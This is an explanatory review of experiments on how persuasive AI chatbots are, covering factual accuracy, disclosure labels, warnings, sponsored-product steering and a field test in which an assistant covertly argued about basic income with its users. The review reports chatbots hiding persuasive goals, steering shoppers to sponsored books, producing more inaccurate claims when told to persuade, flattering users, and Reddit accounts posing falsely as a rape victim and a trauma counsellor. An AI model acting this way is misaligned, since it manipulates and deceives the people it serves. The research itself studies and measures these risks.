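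The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation would not be enough, because answers can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. For example, someone who happened to give an extreme answer the first time will probably give a milder one the second time.

Averaged across conditions, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points further. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

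To find out what drove the effect, the researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies, on downloadable models | 2.3 |
| The same software on companies' own leading models | 0.6 |
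| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but what companies do after the initial training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the gain they would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

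At each turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicts which draft will change the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sends that one. With this selection step, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence operation could therefore run everything on its own machines and still get most of the persuasive power of a leading model.

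Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given the public concern about targeted political messages. The researchers gave models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender, party and other details. No method added more than one point. But these experiments used strangers, and a real assistant may know far more about its user after months of conversation.

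### Denser information and lower accuracy

Strategies that psychologists had recommended for people, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most successful instruction told the model to persuade with facts and evidence, so Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, 466,769 in all, and had an AI model with web search rate their accuracy. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

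About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the models were told to use facts and evidence. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made with this combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

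The false claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reports that chatbots are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. An operator who wants to persuade therefore doesn't need to tell the chatbot to lie, and an outsider who looked only for that instruction would miss the problem.

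The researchers randomised the instructions and the training, which changed the length and style of the replies as well as the number of factual claims. The link between factual claims and persuasion is strong, but these experiments alone therefore could not establish that the claims caused the shift.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of this shift remained a month later. People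 who initially opposed the candidate moved most.

Scientific American reports that the shifts were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, who discussed their countries' 2025 elections. The largest shifts, of more than ten points, came from a smaller experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had known of Trump for years and had probably settled their opinion of him, but few are likely to have thought much about psychedelics policy.

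A shift of 2 to 3 points is small compared with the results for policies, but large for a presidential election. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a person can feel slightly warmer towards a candidate without changing their vote.

Lin and colleagues also found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success, out of 27 strategies the chatbots used. Most of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although both had instructions to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know. If so, two campaigns could give a chatbot the same instructions to be truthful and still misinform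 voters to different degrees.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders across 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. In the experiments on opinions, each persuasive conversation was about one of ten UK policies, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In most of the human groups, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

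| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 paid hours of research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
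| 43 of these debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | The facts-and-evidence instruction | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims than before, but any improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

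In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then tested a restricted version of the AI that averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

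This is better evidence for the role of information than the 2025 experiments provided, because the researchers changed the amount of text directly. Participants rated the restricted AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Length, speed and the number of claims still changed together, but when the researchers analysed the numbers of claims and words jointly, the number of claims predicted persuasion better.

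The AI's advantage therefore depends on where the conversation takes place. A fake account would lose most of that advantage by sending short replies at a believable human pace. An assistant could keep it, because users already expect long, instant answers full of facts. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that was false.

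The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. A friend, a doctor or a candidate visiting voters at home might be more persuasive. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to prevent people from using AI-written text, which may have slowed those who normally paste in prepared answers.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants answered the same questions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. A 1.5-point lead for the AI after that many months is remarkable for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, but it is too small to support the idea that a single conversation converts people.

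### From opinions to donations and petitions

Because people can say they agree without giving anything up, the same team also measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

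A change of opinion does not necessarily lead to political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real UK petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

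The instructions and models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of instruction and model in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The instruction to use facts and evidence was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

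An influence operation might want to change people's opinions or their actions. An operation that tries to bring sympathisers onto the streets, or to keep them at home on election day, does not need to change anyone's opinion, so an experiment that measured only opinions would miss its success. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and nobody has shown that chatbots can persuade people to take more demanding political action on this scale.

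### Labels that identify AI, and disclosures of its instructions

A common proposal for protecting people is to tell them that they are talking to an AI, which EU law has required since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much this helps, with 1,500 UK adults and 60 issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was told to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The survey introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

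The groups differed only in the information shown around the chat window. The control group saw no label. The AI-label group saw a card before the conversation stating that the content was AI-generated, and a banner during the conversation. The full-disclosure group saw the same label, but its card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

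Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with full disclosure. The shift without a label was about half a standard deviation (SD), since 3.7 points equalled 0.15 SD in this sample. That is roughly five times the effect that leaving Facebook had on news knowledge.

The experiment provides evidence that the AI label made practically no difference, which is a stronger result than failing to find a statistically significant effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided beforehand to treat any difference under 3.7 points as practically nothing. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to 2, well inside that limit. Nearly 98% of the AI-label group remembered seeing the label.

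The likely reason is that the label told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no benefit from labeling written messages either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human.

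Labelling a chatbot as AI may still matter when people would otherwise mistake it for a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots reduced belief in health conspiracies despite being recognisable as AI. The study's 554 participants changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to a person, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. This suggests that labels could do more against fake human accounts than against assistants and companion apps, whose users already know they are talking to AI.

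Full disclosure made the chatbot somewhat less persuasive by making people more critical. Those who had read the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative, silently argued back more and felt colder towards the chatbot. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

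The control group already knew that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them. Full disclosure halved the effect compared with this group, which suggests that some further detail mattered, whether the exact position, the method or the instruction to hide the goal. The experiment cannot separate these because everyone in the full-disclosure group saw all three. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since many participants changed their minds even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

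Disclosing a chatbot's instructions is a flawed defence against influence operations because the operator has to supply them, and an operation that exists to deceive will withhold them or provide false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should therefore be binding and open to outside checks.

### Sponsored books and concealed persuasion

Disclosure helped shoppers much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose an ebook to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

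Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
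| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that chance could explain. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. Even the largest of these falls would remove only about a third of the promoting chatbot's 39-point advantage over the search engine. The interval therefore excludes a reduction as large as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

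The two disclosures gave people different kinds of information. A "Sponsored" label is familiar from online shopping and doesn't imply that the book is bad. Someone who wants a detective novel may reasonably choose a sponsored one. Learning that a chatbot was ordered to hide a persuasive goal is more alarming, and people can respond by distrusting its arguments.

The tasks also differed. People usually have some opinion about a public policy and can think of objections, while a shopper facing a long catalogue has few opinions to defend and relies on the chatbot to narrow the choice. These explanations are plausible but untested. An experiment that showed shoppers the chatbot's full instructions, or showed voters only a short "Sponsored" label, would help distinguish between them.

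The share of people steered to sponsored books was about 20 percentage points lower with the chatbot that hid its intent than with the one that promoted them freely, probably because subtle hints are weaker than open recommendations. That chatbot still steered far more people than the search engine did. Only 14.6% of its users reported any steering, so a covert campaign would probably accept the smaller effect.

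Participants' choices also changed fairly little after they learned which books were sponsored. They could exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it. After the disclosure, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books.

### Warnings about persuasion, flattery and bias

A general warning about AI persuasion does not require the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text just before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. The text explained that such systems can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). It did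 not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position their chatbot would argue for. This detail made no clear difference. The warnings reduced opinion change by 3.5 points with it and 3.2 points without it. However, each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from adding the detail.

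These results fit those of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr better than they first appear to. In both cases, information about motives roughly halved the effect, while information about the chatbot's identity alone had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's experiments may even underestimate the proportional reduction. They had no group without a persuasive conversation, and the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's initial view, so part of the measured change was probably the ordinary drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which a warning could not have prevented.

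Longer instruction can also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people act as a language model being trained. The exercise made them less likely to be persuaded by AI in several realistic situations. They also rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but those ratings did not predict who would resist persuasion, so it is unclear what they learned that helped.

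Warnings seem not to reduce a chatbot's influence when it takes the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The most explicit banner reduced their sense of being right by 0.09 standard deviations (interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02), so a small benefit remains possible.

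Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners did not weaken. People also have less reason to look for objections when a chatbot agrees with them. Many influence operations try to harden existing views instead of reversing them, and warnings may offer little protection against that. This evidence comes from quarrels between people, although the researchers cite similar results for overconfidence in political discussions.

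Scepticism can also make accurate information less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT discussed economics with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with economists' consensus on a topic such as rent control or trade deficits. The chatbot was told to argue for the consensus and remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

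This message about bias reduced the correction by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34% of the control group abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who saw the message. Those who saw it also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. People responded to full disclosure in the same way in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

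Both an honest educator and a hostile campaign can therefore use the same defence. An operation that cannot influence an assistant's answers could instead spread the idea that the assistant is politically biased, making its accurate answers less convincing. In all of these political experiments, though, much of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning. None tested whether a warning still works after weeks of use, when people may have stopped reading it.

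### Paying for the conversation

The researchers arranged the conversations in these experiments and paid everyone who took part. Participants could not change the subject, ask for help with other work or close the app without leaving the study. In the largest British experiments, people could stop after two exchanges and keep their basic pay, and most went on much longer. That suggests some real interest, but online survey workers are used to finishing tasks, and people who dislike politics may never sign up for such a study.

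Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that, including that cost, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They concluded that campaigns would still struggle to reach enough people for chatbots to pose a substantial threat at the time, but expected the risk to rise as more people used them.

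An assistant that people already use avoids that cost, but it can persuade them only if the subject comes up. When Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion in ordinary use, the effect was about a tenth of that of one openly persuasive conversation. In the paid experiments, participants also rate their opinion within minutes of the conversation, before they have heard a rival campaign, read the news or talked to anyone who disagrees.

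A campaign's reach matters as much as its persuasive skill. If a campaign got 2% of voters to hold a conversation that moved each of them by 13 points, average opinion across all voters would move by 0.26 points. If the effect then faded to 1.9 points, as it did in the September 2026 follow-up, the average shift would be about 0.04 points.

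## A covertly persuasive assistant in ordinary use

Researchers have to let people use a chatbot for their own purposes to measure its reach and persuasive skill together. Velez and colleagues did this in the summer of 2026 with an assistant they built and 3,160 American voters they recruited to use it. For eight weeks, they had it argue covertly with some of the voters about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum without conditions. The assistant slipped its arguments into conversations about other subjects, and the users were not told.

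### How the experiment worked

The assistant looked and worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers asked people who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write down their preferences, so the new assistant would suit them from the start.

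For the first four weeks, participants did paid weekly tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims, and got used to the product. None of their assistants argued about basic income during this time. Participants' average trust in the product rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A computer then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
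|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income when an opening arose | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | A chatbot argued against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

In the covert group, supporters of basic income got arguments against it and opponents got arguments for it. The assistant was supposed to raise the subject briefly, only where it fitted, and at most once per conversation. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

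Basic income was a favourable issue for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and conversations about jobs, money or AI offer natural openings to bring it up. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that studies basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

The final survey asked three questions about basic income before and after a short, openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot. The researchers used the first answers to measure the effect of the eight weeks, and the second to measure the effect of a single conversation like those in earlier experiments. About 81% of each group completed the survey, so uneven dropout, the main worry about the AI deactivation study, is not a problem here.

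### Eight weeks compared with one conversation

The single open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the three questions combined | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
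| Shift on a yes-or-no vote for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The yes-or-no vote is hypothetical. The researchers counted people who supported the payment as voting for it and everyone else, including neutral people, as voting against it.

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval reaches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question on basic income, detected no effect and showed no clear sign of one building up. The evidence that the effect is small is much stronger than the evidence that it exists, because even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

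### Why the covert effect was so small

The assistant seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, an average of a little over two conversations per person. It never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the group.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on the home page. The share rose to 60% in three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Many other issues would have come up even less often. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

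The complier calculation used for deactivation experiments can show how much this rarity matters. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. That puts the effect on the people reached at:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Reaching everyone with these arguments would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, to about 0.07 SD, which is about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation. The rarity of the arguments explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the two results. This assumes that mentions in which the assistant took no side had no effect. If those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, the true effect of the arguments was below 0.07 SD.

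Brevity probably explains part of the remaining gap. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark has little room for the facts that made chatbots persuasive in the assigned experiments.

Timing also matters, because participants rated their opinions immediately after the open conversation, while many had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. About 24% of those surveyed had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those reached. Membership in this group depended on what people talked about, so these figures are only suggestive.

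The tenfold figure compares a fresh open effect with a covert effect that had partly worn off. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the large British experiments of 2025, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open effect had faded similarly, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, only twice the covert effect on the people reached.

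Secrecy seems to be a smaller obstacle. In a pilot during the first four weeks, in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It covertly argued to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The covert argument moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect on basic income, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. About nine weeks after the pilot ended, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it suggests that a hidden slant can work well once people are discussing the subject.

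In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants consulted an AI adviser about a purchase or a personal problem, and some advisers secretly promoted a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden promotion shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. At least three-quarters of participants with a misleading adviser still called it helpful. The decisions came from prepared scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, so people had less reason to resist than they would on a political question they cared about.

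Velez and colleagues also tested whether people with more exposure changed their minds more. They used conversations from before the eight weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger in the top third.

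This test was too weak to show whether more frequent persuasion worked better. If each persuasive conversation contributed equally to the overall effect of 0.034 SD, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, which is less than the margin of error.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group rated the assistant slightly higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and on feeling biased (0.12 SD). The open conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. The small average rise in the covert group could mean that most people noticed nothing and a few noticed clearly, since many never encountered the subject.

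The covert group was also less willing to recommend the assistant to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who dislike a product can switch to another. The evidence is tentative, because all four differences only just reached significance after correction for the number of questions asked, and the covert group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did.

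The covert group also sent about as many messages as everyone else, but that is weak evidence of whether annoyed users would leave. Participants were paid for their conversations, which gave people who might have abandoned an ordinary product a reason to stay. On the other hand, the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users would be.

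### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger users. Their experiment supports this conclusion for a subject that users have not raised, but less well for other forms of covert influence. Some of the limitations they list could weaken the conclusion, while others could strengthen it.

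Several features of the study made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Opinions on the issue should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. The weekly payments and added economic topics also gave the assistant more chances to persuade than ordinary use would.

Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers gave the assistant a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade, although the British experiments found that such training can make a model considerably more persuasive. They also did not give it slanted sources on basic income. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the persuasion began, whereas someone may have relied on ChatGPT for years.

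A company could give its assistant stronger instructions to persuade, but users might like the replies less. The researchers took opening messages from covert conversations and generated a new reply to each under the open-persuasion instruction. A model that predicts users' preferences rated the original covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. A company could instead slant its assistant's answers to the left or right across many subjects. This would create far more opportunities to persuade, but it would also leave more evidence for outside auditors to find.

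The experiment's overall estimate also averages two campaigns with different effects. The covert effect was 0.057 SD when the assistant argued for basic income and 0.022 SD when it argued against. The assistant had more trouble working the case against into conversations. It raised the subject in 1.8 conversations per person, compared with 3.0 when arguing in favor, and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. A company promoting basic income would make only the easier case, so 0.057 SD may be the better guide to what it could achieve. The comparison between the two campaigns was not planned in advance, and both figures are uncertain.

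A real campaign would also reach people who already agreed with it. Velez and colleagues had the assistant argue only against people's existing views, or in a random direction for people who had none, so they could not tell whether covertly reinforcing people's views hardens those views or makes people more likely to act on them.

The largest gap in the research is that nobody has yet run an experiment of this kind on the answers to voters' own political questions. An assistant that is asked about a candidate doesn't need to find a way to bring up politics, and the social media pilot suggests that a slant in its answer could have a larger effect. But these conversations are uncommon. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the campaign was under way. The people who start them are also likely to follow politics closely and hold firmer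 views.

### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over

The field experiment bears on a wider dispute about AI persuasion. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Hackenburg and colleagues as concluding that AI can out-persuade people, and that the remaining questions are how, where and on whose behalf it will do so. Several writers accept the laboratory results but doubt that we can infer much about elections from them.

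Before the field results existed, Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the easy part. In his view, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The field experiment fits both points, since most of the assistant's conversations offered no chance to persuade, and the people it did reach changed their views little.

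Simon's argument about attention applies better to campaigns than to AI companies, which already have their users' attention and could change a hidden instruction at almost no cost. The companies would still face the second difficulty, that people do not easily change their minds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that if campaigns had superhuman persuasion, its effects should have been visible in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli adds that covert operations using ChatGPT have found almost no audience.

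The advertising figures are weak evidence about chatbots. AI-made advertisements test whether cheaper production wins votes, not whether conversation does. A party can also lose even if its advertising helps it a little. The field experiment suggests that covert persuasion would have an effect of one point at most, which pollsters who miss by four points could not detect.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand people targeted. Campaigns use this texting mainly to hear from more voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, so some of it was never meant to persuade. Even so, a persuasive chatbot that so few people answer cannot change many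 votes.

All this evidence comes from sources outsiders can examine, such as election results, public posts and campaigns' own reports. It gives good reason to think AI-written posts and texts have had little effect so far. But it is much less informative about private assistants, where a slanted answer would leave no public trace and a small effect would not show up in the polls.

Linch (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to AI's apparently small effects in the world than to experiments. The placement also depends partly on Linch's definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping mass opinion. A chatbot can beat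 a champion debater at typed argument without being good at any of these.

Linch also argues that experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch reports that these accounts did better than about 98% of human users, whereas OpenAI's own test on arguments in the style of that forum had put the same model at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally keep such lies out of experiments, but they wouldn't restrain an influence operation.

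The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of arguments, while the Zurich researchers looked at whether people changed their minds. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. The Reddit case is therefore good evidence that deception can help a chatbot persuade willing listeners, but it provides little evidence about unwilling ones.

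*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. This prediction is based on how earlier media worked. It could be wrong if people began to rely on assistants for voting advice as they already do for recipes or tax rules.

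### Small effects in close elections

The best reply to the sceptics is that a covert campaign does not need a large effect if it reaches enough people. Velez and colleagues themselves note that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election.

Joe Biden won Georgia in the 2020 presidential election by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose that 30% of voters, or 1.5 million people, had used the same assistant, and that a hidden instruction had moved 1% of them from Biden to Donald Trump. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, those 15,000 people would have changed the margin by 30,000 votes, more than enough to reverse the result.

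However, the 1% comes from an issue chosen because opinions on it were easy to change. In the assigned experiments, a conversation moved Americans' opinions of presidential candidates only about a quarter as much as it moved British opinions on policies. If the instruction's effect were smaller by the same proportion, it would have moved about 3,750 people and changed the margin by 7,500 votes, too few to reverse the result in Georgia but enough in a closer race. The 1% is also uncertain, and the true figure could be zero or more than three times as large.

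Testing could make small effects more valuable. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested their advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others by a small but meaningful amount, and it was hard to predict which without testing them. Testing mainly benefited campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisements widely. An AI company could test hidden instructions on more people than any campaign could afford to survey, then use the most effective one with all its users.

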